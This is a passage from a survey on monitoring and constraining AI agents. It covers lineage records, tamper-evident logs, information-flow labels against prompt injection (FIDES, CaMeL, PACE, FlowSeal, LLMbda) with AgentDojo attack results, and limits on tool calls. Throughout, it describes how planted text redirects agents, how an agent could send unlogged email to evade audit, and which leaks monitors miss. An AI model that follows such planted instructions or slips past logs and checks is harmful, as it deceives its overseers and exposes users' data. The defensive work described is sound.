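Data from another firm's tool arrives without its history. If the competitor's prices come from a data vendor, the operator can record the vendor's name, the request and the reply. The vendor's systems hold the record of whether it read the price that morning, copied it from a year-old table or estimated it with a model. Unless the vendor sends that record with the price, the operator's graph begins at the reply. Wang and colleagues observe that research on linking claims to sources usually takes each source as given, which leaves this earlier history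 untraced.

### Deletion and the copies it must reach

Lineage helps with erasing data as well as explaining it. Suppose the client's contact asks the company to delete her details, and the company removes her row from the customer database. Her name may still be in the agent's notes, a summary of those notes, a cached prompt, the chart agent's copy, and the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that search software uses to find text by meaning. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion is complete only when it has reached all these copies. Someone first has to find them by following the arrows forward from the deleted row.

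Software can add entries to an append-only log but can't remove them. This makes the history of the data auditable, but the entries may include a contact's name, which the software then can't delete. Ding and colleagues found no work that reconciles auditability with deletion. The operator could log a fingerprint of each item instead of its content, but then nobody could use the log to reproduce the run.

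Of 435 works coded by the operations on stored information they dealt with, 269 covered retrieval, 200 writing, 88 auditing and 66 forgetting. Only 27 covered rollback, which means undoing decisions that a bad record caused. One work could count towards several operations. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupt, or what resources it took.

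These counts describe a selected collection, not the whole field. A second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, agreed on the operations 82% of the time. Ding and colleagues aimed many of their searches at rare topics such as deletion and rollback, so the imbalance probably isn't due to a failure to look for them. The imbalance is also shrinking, as the share of works that touched on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

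### Replaying a run

An operator who has stored the result of every step can play the run back. Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, present a Python library that does this. A developer wraps each model call or tool call in the library, which then gives the step an identifier:

$$I = H(p, k, a, x)$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. $x$ is the step's input, $k$ is its kind, $a$ is the attempt number, and $p$ is the identifier of the previous step. Because $p$ is included, the same database query gets a different identifier if the agent took different steps to reach it. Pollard also records refused attempts, so an investigator can see that an agent tried another address before it used the right one.

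In strict replay, Pollard looks up the identifier, checks that the stored result still matches its fingerprint, and returns that result without running the tool. If anything is missing or different, the replay fails. By contrast, some agent frameworks resume from a saved checkpoint and run the later steps again, which could send the client a second email. In Syed and Silaghi's own tests, strict replay made no external calls in 155 observations.

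A strict replay reproduces only the recorded run, so it can't show whether the competitor's price was correct then or is correct now. It also can't show whether the price page influenced the email, because testing that requires a new model call with the page removed.

### Altered entries and missing ones

A client or auditor may have reason to doubt a log that the operator could have edited. Wang and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of tracing systems and found none that reported protection against later changes. Without such protection, a reader has to trust whoever stores the trace. They also found that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the whole chain from source to effect. They built their collection by following citations from 15 chosen works, so they may have missed protected systems, and no independent second coder checked their ratings.

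A hash chain makes changes visible. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that also covers the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes the recipient in entry 3, $h_3$ and every later fingerprint no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole store can avoid the mismatch by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 3 onwards, or can delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still matches. To catch either change, the operator must keep the final fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as with an outside auditor.

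Syed and Silaghi use this kind of chain in Pollard and state the same condition. In their tests, it detected all 1,470 deliberate alterations and raised no alarms on 120 unaltered records. Some descriptive data is outside the chain, so changes to it go undetected.

The chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent writes a helper function that sends email directly, as in the example from Kaptein and colleagues, the log has no entry for that email and every fingerprint still matches. Pollard also misses any call that the developer didn't wrap.

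Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes comparing the log with what has changed in the world. Before the run, the software takes a snapshot of a chosen set of objects, such as the files in a shared folder. After the run, it takes another. Let $D$ be the observed changes and $S$ the actions that the log lists as approved and successfully carried out. The check passes if both contain the same pairs of operation and target, the same number of times:

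$$\{(\text{operation}, \text{target})\}_D = \{(\text{operation}, \text{target})\}_S$$

For the quarterly report, the snapshot could include the mail server's own list of sent messages. If the log contains one email to the client and the server lists two, someone or something sent an email that was not logged. A forged entry shows up as a logged action with no matching change. Comparing the log with the snapshot also catches a call that failed without an error message and an action that affected the wrong target.

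Metere lists several failures that it would miss:

- The agent sends the right client an email with another customer's figures. The operation and the target match, and the check ignores content.
- The agent reads data and leaks it through a channel that neither the log nor the snapshot covers.
- Another person changes the same files during the run, so the observed changes are not all the agent's.

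$D$ would also not show a change that someone reverses before the second snapshot. The comparison happens after the action, so it can stop the next step but can't recall the email.

Metere tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs. A fifth were clean, and each of the rest had one of the four faults that the check should catch. The check raised no false alarms and missed no faults. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the check compares two lists and the test inserted exactly the mismatches that such a comparison finds. A second test used requests written by models from ten families and combined the check with a scanner for sensitive data. The system stopped 76.3% of 4,816 hostile requests and none of 4,908 legitimate ones. Metere attributes the misses to the attacking model's failure to produce real attacks. He is affiliated with Enclawed, and both tests come from his own work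 on the Enclawed software.

### Record-keeping duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require logs from AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which will include some agents. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists product safety laws, which cover goods such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under Annex III, while one that writes quarterly reports would probably fall under neither annex.

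A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. The required level of traceability depends on the system's purpose.

The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the compliance guide *Record-keeping* advises developers to decide what to log based on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

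Article 12 doesn't mention links between sources and outputs, or protection against tampering. A trace of timed events might therefore comply in some cases, even if nobody could use it to find the source of a disputed figure. Articles 19 and 26 cover how long companies must keep their logs.

After a postponement in 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

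## Blocking actions by the origin of their data

A lineage record lets an investigator trace the report email back to its sources after the agent has sent it. An enforcement point can use the same information to block the email before the agent sends it, if each item of data carries a label summarizing its origin. Computer scientists call this method information-flow control.

### Readers, trust and the rule for combining them

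Dorothy Denning gave the method its mathematical form in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Every item has a label, and the labels are ordered by how restrictive they are. Information may move only to places whose label is at least as restrictive as its own. Any two labels also have a combined label, the least restrictive one that keeps the restrictions of both. Mathematicians call a set ordered this way a lattice.

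Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the idea to agents. Their labels have two parts: the set $S$ of people who may read the item, and a mark $t$ that is either "trusted" or "untrusted". Data that draws on two items gets the label

$$(S_1, t_1) \sqcup (S_2, t_2) = (S_1 \cap S_2,\; t_1 \sqcup t_2)$$

The intersection $S_1 \cap S_2$ keeps only the people who may read both items. The combined mark is "trusted" only if both inputs are trusted. For the quarterly report, the labels might look like this:

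| Item | Who may read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Everyone | Trusted |
| Client's invoices | Employee, manager, client | Trusted |
| Finance rows, including profit margins | Employee, manager | Trusted |
| Competitor's price page | Everyone | Untrusted |
| Report draft (all of the above combined) | Employee, manager | Untrusted |

Costa and colleagues check two policies before a tool call. The first allows data to be sent only if every recipient is in the data's reader set. The client is not in the draft's reader set, so this policy blocks the email. The second allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The price page is untrusted and influenced the email, so this policy blocks it too. Leaving out the finance rows would satisfy the first policy but not the second.

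The agent needs both policies. With only the reader check, text planted on the price page could still make the agent send the client something that the client is allowed to read but that the employee never asked it to send.

The order of steps matters too, because fetching a web page sends an address to the competitor's server. If the agent has already read the finance rows, the address it writes may go only to those allowed to read the rows. The competitor isn't one of them, so a strict check blocks the fetch. The check allows the same fetch if the agent makes it before reading the rows.

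### Planning without reading the data

A language model works from its whole context, so the cautious assumption is that everything in the context influenced everything the model writes. Under this assumption, once the model reads one untrusted page, all its later tool calls are untrusted. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed avoiding this with two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while the other reads that data but has no tools.

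CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines this split with labels. Going by the description that Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, it would handle the quarterly report roughly as follows:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and writes a program: query the invoices, query the finance database, fetch the price page, extract the prices, compose the report, send it.
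2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out these steps. It labels each value according to its source and works out the labels of anything computed from it.
3. When the program needs the prices, it hands the page to the second model, which returns them as values and can't call a tool.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the inputs with the policy for that tool.
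5. If the program fails, the planning model writes another version. CaMeL censors the error messages, because they may contain text from the page.

The planning model chose the steps before the agent fetched the page, so the page can supply a false price but normally can't add a step that emails a stranger.

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. It hides data instead:

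1. The employee's request enters the context with the label "everyone, trusted".
2. The agent fetches the price page. The page's label is more restrictive than that of the context, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context keeps its label.
3. The model asks an isolated model without tools to write a price comparison from that variable. The answer goes into a second variable, which gets the combined label of everything behind it.
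4. The model requests an email to the client and gives the second variable as the text.
5. FIDES replaces the name with the contents and checks the labels. The decision to send and the address are trusted, and only the text is untrusted. A policy can accept this combination.

Hiding the data makes the check more precise than a rule based on the path alone. An agent that has loaded the finance rows into a variable can still email the canteen menu, because the two labels never mix. Text that draws on the finance rows keeps the rows' reader set, so the client can't receive it without an authorised exception. The isolated model can still be manipulated. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes it return an empty summary.

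In some tasks, the planning model's next step depends on the content of the data. Suppose a user asks the agent to check the inbox and set up a meeting if someone has requested one. FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no and then pass it to the planning model. A policy may allow this because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

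### The cost in completed tasks

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test with planted instructions. The attack figures exclude cases that the researchers believed AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
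|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the four columns, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. Handling variables makes tasks harder for the model, which sometimes confused their names or didn't use the isolated model when it should have. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

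The zeros in the last column depend on correct labels. AgentDojo has none, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The result is good evidence that the checks work once the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often an operator who has never seen the attacks would label the data correctly.

Later tests found a similar drop in the tasks CaMeL completes when its policy checks are on. Garby and colleagues reran it in 2026 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with GPT-5.2 and with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, it completed 18 with each model. The confidence intervals are wide because there are only 16 tasks, but the drop is large. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a more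 flexible system, in which the model that reads untrusted data may call tools as long as the labels permit it. Garby and colleagues report that this system completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, and that CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

In the banking reruns, the split between planning and reading stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. Across both models, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off and 0 of 588 with them on. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include. But the split can fail. When one task was to read a file and follow its instructions, the planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file said, so the file again controlled the steps.

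That task also shows that imprecise labels cause only part of the loss. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, and Costa and colleagues count refusing these tasks as intended behaviour. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about the Slack tasks, many of which need data flows that no secure policy would allow. A better tracking method would not recover these tasks, because someone has to decide that the particular file deserves trust.

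### How labels spread

The rest of the loss comes from labels spreading to data that doesn't need them. The quarterly report agent reads the finance rows, writes a note about the client's preferred format, and later uses the note in an email. The note may contain nothing from the finance database, but the model had the rows in its context, so the note inherits their list of permitted readers, and so does the email. Labels only become more restrictive under the combination rule, a problem researchers call label creep. In a long task, this can continue until the agent can hardly send anything to anyone.

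An operator can slow the spread by dividing the work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that pass results to one another during random tasks. Most of the experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls. An agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task, and nothing could remove it. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it:

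$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{tool calls with a sensitive label}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

They compared each layout with an ideal one in which agents send results directly to the agents that need them. When 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points over the ideal, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about 3. The share fell when more agents divided the work, and fell further when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. However, adding agents with direct connections also adds connections to monitor. If every agent can reach every other, the number of connections grows with the square of the number of agents.

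For the quarterly report, this suggests a separate finance agent that reads the database and passes on only a growth figure. The other agents stay free of the finance label until they receive the figure, which carries the label because it depends on the database rows. Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone can't solve the problem and that systems also need authorised ways to relax labels. Their simulation involved no language model, and a policy wouldn't always refuse a call with a sensitive label, so the share of such calls is only a rough guide to lost work.

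A second approach is to track more precisely what the model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that this is difficult because a model processes text from many sources as a single stream, whereas conventional software keeps values in separate variables that a tracker can label one by one. An operator could label each passage by the website it came from, but would still have to work out which passages affected the output. The paper suggests graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source.

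Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a smaller set of messages sufficient for a similar answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only their labels, since the model wasn't given the rest. This requires extra model calls. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs flowed into a tool call and drops the labels of the others. It removed 50.0% of the label creep on an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, while the best rival method removed 38.3%. It missed a real flow in 3.9% of the agent's runs. Almost all the attacks in the test kept their labels, and none got past the trust policy. A lost label matters only when a check depends on it, but the operator is now relying on an estimate that is sometimes wrong instead of a fixed rule.

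### Influence, authority and ownership

Three other 2026 systems move further away from using a single label for the whole context. One tries to measure influence directly, another gives more weight to what the user authorised, and the third focuses on the owners of private records.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for three kinds of influence. The wording of the price page may turn up in the email, perhaps rephrased. The page may change which tool the agent calls without leaving a trace in the text. Or the agent may save something from the page and use it next quarter. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the run that includes stored memories, and compares texts by meaning to find rephrased content. If it finds none, it removes or alters the source and checks whether the agent would still have taken the action.

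Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, drawn from 20 agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it flagged were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. This comparison probably understates FIDES. Cai and colleagues treat it as a tracker of known paths between tools, and count it as missing a case where a poisoned search result changes the agent's choice of tool. In Costa and colleagues' design for FIDES, any call by a model that has read the search result is untrusted, whichever tool it names, and the trust policy would block it. FIDES also flags harmless flows by design, because it has to prevent harmful ones. Wang and colleagues list both systems among works that had not yet been peer reviewed.

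As it stands, NeuroTaint can't replace such a check because it examines the log after the run, when the email has already gone out. It flags suspicious flows for a person to review.

In *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software turns the user's authenticated request into a permission before the call, with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. For the quarterly report, the permission might cover one email to the client's contact. Neither text from the price page nor anything the model writes can widen it, because the software reads only the request.

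When the model proposes a call, PACE freezes the arguments so that they can't change during the check. It then checks whether the record of the run connects protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect of the call. If so, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to break the connection, which often means blocking the call. PACE also checks whether the permission covers every effect the call would have. An email to the client passes this second check, but an email to a stranger fails regardless of its text.

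Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with models from three families. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. It lowered the agents' task completion rate by at most 3 percentage points compared with no defence. In a smaller test where the attacker adapted to the defence, none of 30 attempts to exceed the user's permission succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be close to 10%.

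When Li and colleagues switched components off one at a time across 1,167 cases, most of the security came from the check on effects and permissions, so these results are weaker evidence for tracking origins than they might seem. Their proof that PACE cuts off recorded paths applies to a stricter configuration than the one they tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the permission covers it, which probably helps explain why so few tasks failed. The user's authority can therefore override the origin of the data, which is reasonable if the request was specific but riskier if it was vague.

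The third system, FlowSeal, deals with people who try to talk a personal assistant into revealing someone's private data. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, first tested an existing defence that instructs the model to ask for consent whenever someone requests information. With this defence, the assistant leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of sensitive items under the attacks it was designed for. In new attacks, the exchange didn't look like a request for information, so the model never recognised that the consent procedure applied, and the assistant leaked 43.8% to 75.6%.

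FlowSeal moves that recognition outside the agent. Each sensitive record carries a label naming its owner, based on where the record came from. Software outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares something and determines where the content would go. If the destination requires it, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records. This model receives none of the conversation, and the agent can't skip the comparison. Across the tests, leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%. Agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% under the best rival defence. With real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage in one type of attack was 0%, compared with 34.7% under a rival defence that prompts the model to check for privacy violations.

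The comparison can find disclosures that word matching would miss, but it relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Shim and colleagues also exclude planted instructions from their threat model and leave them to other defences. FIDES tracks readers as well, but its published tests consist of attacks with planted instructions.

The three sets of figures can't be ranked against each other, because they measure detection in recorded runs, attack success and leaked items respectively. An operator who wants to stop the report email could use PACE or FlowSeal before it is sent, and NeuroTaint would help find flows that their rules missed.

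### Why a guarantee ends where tracking ends

Suppose a program marks a client as "large" and then changes the mark to "small" if confidential revenue is below a threshold. If revenue is high, the program skips the change, and a tracker that updates labels only when the program assigns a value lets the mark keep its public label. Yet anyone who reads "large" and knows how the program works can infer that revenue is not below the threshold, because the program did not take the branch that changes the mark.

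Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s, and Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL. They also found a gap outside CaMeL's interpreter, where ordinary software that isn't tracked can start another attempt after a policy blocks the program. Whether an attempt is blocked can depend on confidential data, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and the tracker doesn't limit the number of attempts.

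FIDES controls data that moves directly into a tool call. Its confidentiality guarantee deliberately excludes what someone who can see the sequence of calls may infer from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything confidential.

Garby and colleagues took a stricter approach with LLMbda, a minimal programming language for agents, designed so that they could prove properties of it. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The current branch also has a label, which records what data the program used to reach that branch. If a branch that depends on confidential data tries to add to a public conversation, the run stops. In the version with the client's size, LLMbda would have prevented the program from changing a public record inside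 the confidential branch.

The resulting theorem compares two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer may not see. What the observer sees must then be compatible in both cases, which means that any difference could disappear if more of the runs finished. A blocked run is itself visible, so a small leak remains. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the probabilities of what the observer sees in the two cases, the difference $\Delta$ between them obeys

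$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) \le \frac{\text{div}(\mu) + \text{div}(\nu)}{2}$$

where div is the probability that a run doesn't finish. For example, if 2% of runs fail to finish with one set of confidential data and 4% with the other, the two cases differ by at most 3 percentage points in the probability of anything the observer might see. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and a proof-checking program has verified it.

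Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda to see whether such strict tracking was practical. Randori first tests its program on artificial data, so errors in the test can't carry untrusted text into the next attempt. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Part of the advantage comes from letting Randori declare chosen data trusted when it writes the plan, before it has read anything from outside. Without that permission, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

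Across three models, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. The labels correctly marked the file as untrusted, but the plan had declared it trusted. Without that declaration, the system blocks the attack, but it would also block payment of a genuine invoice.

The theorem also assumes that all tools and data sources are part of the program. A real company's mail server and databases are outside it, so someone has to label the data that comes from them. Memory creates a similar problem because, as Cai and colleagues point out, labels disappear at the end of a session unless the system stores them with the data. If the agent saves the profit margins as an unlabelled note in March, the check on the June report will find no label that would block them from going to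 the client.

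## Limits on the number of tool calls

Labels restrict what an agent may send and to whom, but limiting how often it acts requires a cap on tool calls. Before each call, the enforcement point adds one to a count and refuses the call if the total exceeds the cap. The hard part is choosing what to count and putting the counter where no call can bypass it.

### What to count, and where

| Quantity | Where the counter has to sit | What a counter elsewhere would miss |
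|---|---|---|
| All calls in a task | At a gateway that every agent, and any code an agent writes, must go through | Helper code that contacts a service directly |
| Calls to one tool | At the service behind the tool | A second tool that reaches the same service |
| Writes per hour | At the system that stores the data | Writes by other agents to the same records |
| Retries | Next to the network, below any software that retries | Repeats that a tool's own software makes after a single request |
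| Agents started | In the software that starts agents, with one total for the whole task | Sub-agents started by other sub-agents |

Failed calls need to count toward the limit too. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) presents a search method for agents on a budget. The method deducts one unit from the call budget for a successful tool call and nothing for a failed one. This makes sense for rationing information, but it is inadequate as a safety limit because an agent that keeps calling a broken tool uses up none of its call budget. Only the method's separate token budget would stop it. A call that appears to fail may also have worked. If the mail server accepts the report but its confirmation gets lost, a retry sends the client a second copy.

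A limit per time window doesn't cap the total. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, gives the example of a rate limiter set to 100 calls per minute, which would still allow 48,000 calls in an eight-hour day. Yu also says that agent frameworks often duplicate rate limiting in several places and leave out cost controls, although the study examines only one framework in detail. If two modules each keep a separate count up to 100, the agent can make 200 calls.

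### How local limits multiply

Delegation causes a larger version of the same problem. Suppose each agent may make 10 calls, with up to 3 attempts at each, and may start 4 sub-agents, down to two levels below the first agent. There can then be 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 agents, and together they can make 21 × 10 × 3 = 630 attempts. In general, with $c$ calls per agent, $a$ attempts per call, $b$ sub-agents per agent and $d$ levels of delegation, the most attempts the task can make is

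$$N = c \cdot a \cdot \sum_{i=0}^{d} b^i$$

A third level would raise the total to 85 agents and 2,550 attempts. If hidden retries in each tool's software send every request three times, the original 630 attempts become 1,890 requests, even though every agent is still within its limit of 10 calls.

The alternative is a single limit on the root task, the one the employee started. Every attempt by any agent counts toward it. With a limit of 60, the gateway refuses the 61st attempt whether the task has one agent or 21. Each call must carry the root task's identifier, and agents must not be able to change it, or a sub-agent could restart the count from zero. Local limits are still useful within the root limit, since otherwise one malfunctioning sub-agent could use up all 60 attempts.

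### Computing the worst case before the run

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, show how to calculate a worst case before an agent starts, even when later steps can send work back to earlier ones. Their software divides a job into steps. Each step has a worker, usually an agent, and a gate, a separate check that the worker can't edit. One attempt is one run of the worker followed by one run of the gate, and step $v$ may have at most $m_v$ attempts. If a step runs out of attempts, the plan may allow a repair, which reruns an earlier step and everything that depends on it, with fresh attempts for each. The plan allows at most $R$ repair rounds in the whole run. The total number of attempts $A$ then satisfies

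$$A \le (R+1)\sum_v m_v$$

For example, if the quarterly report allows 3 attempts at retrieving data, 4 at charts and 5 at the draft, with 2 repair rounds, it can use at most (1 + 2) × (3 + 4 + 5) = 36 attempts. These numbers are in the plan file, so the operator can calculate the maximum without running anything.

The proof that the run must end uses two numbers, the repair rounds left and the attempts left in the current round, which start at (2, 12) in the example. Each attempt lowers the second number. A repair can raise the second number, but it lowers the first, which never increases, so the run can't go on forever.

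The argument depends on a single repair count for the whole run. Suppose the last step checks the draft and sends it back for repair. The check comes after the draft, so the repair reruns the check too. If that restored the check's allowance of repairs, the two steps could repeat forever without either exceeding a limit. The count must also survive a crash, so the software reads it from the stored log. Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard to see whether their test would catch the change, and the test never finished.

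The proof assumes that each run of a worker or gate ends by itself and that no step is waiting for human approval. It also bounds the number of attempts rather than tool calls. If an agent makes 50 calls in each attempt, the 36 attempts in the example become 1,800 calls, so the operator needs a second cap within each attempt. Microsoft's Agent Framework, for instance, caps iterations per request, but that cap alone doesn't limit a job made up of many requests.

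Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the counting with a scripted worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt, under a cap of 10 attempts. They tried nine workloads of 1 to 16 faulty records, and the number of attempts matched the prediction every time. The runs with 12 and 16 faulty records stopped at 10 attempts. In four more runs, the worker stopped making progress, and a second rule ended each run three attempts after the last useful one. These runs each used 3 to 7 fewer attempts than the cap allowed.

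These tests show that the software counts correctly, at least for a single step, but they involved no language model. Limiting attempts also does not ensure that the work gets done. One of the team's own loops used up its whole allowance on every run because the agent process was returning empty output. A limit written in a plan file has no effect unless the software enforces it, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own system did not always do so.

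### Circuit breakers

A cap high enough for difficult tasks allows a lot of useless or harmful repetition in easy ones. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, October 2026) adds a rule based on whether the agent's actions are working. The paper describes an architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across a company's machines. The agents have no direct connection to the Kubernetes control interface, so their tool calls go through a gateway, which can count them.

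Each agent and each session has its own budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, tokens and spending. If every alert starts a new session, ten alerts create ten new session budgets, and only the agent's budget limits the total.

On top of the budgets there is a circuit breaker, a rule that cuts off further action when a pattern suggests that something is wrong. It hands the incident to a person in any of three cases:

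- The agent has repeatedly failed to fix the same object.
- The policy engine has repeatedly refused the agent's requests.
- A change has not improved the signal that started the task.

Narasimha gives the example of an application that fails because of a database fault. The agent keeps restarting the application, which makes the outage worse. Each restart is a permitted action, and ten of them might fit easily under a cap of 100 calls. A breaker that opens after the third failed restart would stop the agent much sooner.

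The paper gives no thresholds or measurements. The third trigger looks the hardest to set, because some repairs take time to work. If an application needs five minutes to recover and the breaker checks after one minute, it will interrupt a successful repair. Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. This is plausible, but the paper offers no incident data to support it.

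### Weighting calls by what they touch

A simple limit on the number of tool calls counts every call equally, whatever it does. A cap of 100 would let an agent delete 100 customer accounts but stop it from reading 101 price pages. One remedy is to set different rules for different kinds of action. In Narasimha's architecture, reads in production run automatically, most changes need approval, and the system refuses deletions outright.

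Muruaga offers a finer scale. Besides the approval score for individual actions, his gateway keeps a running total based on the resources that the agent touches. Each resource $r$ has a score

$$\text{blast}(r) = 0.4 \cdot \text{scope}(r) + 0.4 \cdot \text{irrev}(r) + 0.2 \cdot \text{sens}(r)$$

where scope measures how many people or systems are affected, irrev how hard the effect is to undo, and sens how sensitive the data is. All three run from 0 to 1. The gateway refuses a call if its score would take the session's total over a ceiling. The table gives Muruaga's example scores. The last column recalculates them with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which a company might prefer if it worried most about privacy.

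| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Default score | Privacy-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| External email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Under a ceiling of 2, an agent could use the production database twice (1.76 in total) and then change one calendar entry (0.14), but it couldn't send an email afterwards.

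By default, one use of the production database counts about as much as six calendar entries, a surprisingly small difference that falls far short of treating one deletion as worse than a thousand reads. The score is also set per resource, so reading a database counts as much as deleting it. Muruaga partly makes up for this with a separate ceiling on irreversible effects and with the approval rule. An operator who wants no deletions without permission should rely on those rules, because a running total would allow the first deletion if enough budget was left.

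The organisation that runs the gateway assigns the scores when it deploys the system, and the agent can't change them. Muruaga suggests deriving the ceiling from the company's existing business-impact analysis. His only constraint on the scores is that a resource rated higher than another on all three factors can't score lower overall. The production database scores highest in the table with the default weights, but the customer record scores highest with the privacy weights. An operations team and a privacy team could each defend their own choice of weights. Muruaga's benchmark results depend mainly on his rules about forbidden combinations and declared intent, so they don't show which weights are better.

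When an agent delegates, its sub-agent gets a lower ceiling, by default 70% of the delegating agent's. If the first agent has a ceiling of 1, its sub-agent has 0.7, which is too low to touch a customer record, send an external email or use the production database. The sub-agent also inherits the amount already used. Authority therefore shrinks along a chain of agents, whereas ordinary local limits would let it grow with each added agent. Muruaga's proof covers only a single chain, so it doesn't bound the total that four sub-agents working in parallel can use.

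### Agents that know how many calls they have left

An operator still has to decide how many calls to allow. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested caps from 10 to 50 calls on an agent that answers questions from databases of linked facts. Accuracy rose sharply up to a cap of 30 and then levelled off. On the larger question set, the agent ran out of calls on 118 of 258 questions under a cap of 10, but on only 11 under a cap of 30. The average question needed about 13 turns, so a cap near the average would have cut off many of the harder ones.

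This agent was told its budget at the start and warned when about 80% was gone. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such information helps. After each tool result, the researchers added a short note to the model's context giving the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. They compared agents with and without the note on three sets of difficult research questions, using three models from 2025 and a cap of 100 calls per tool. The agents with the note did better in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

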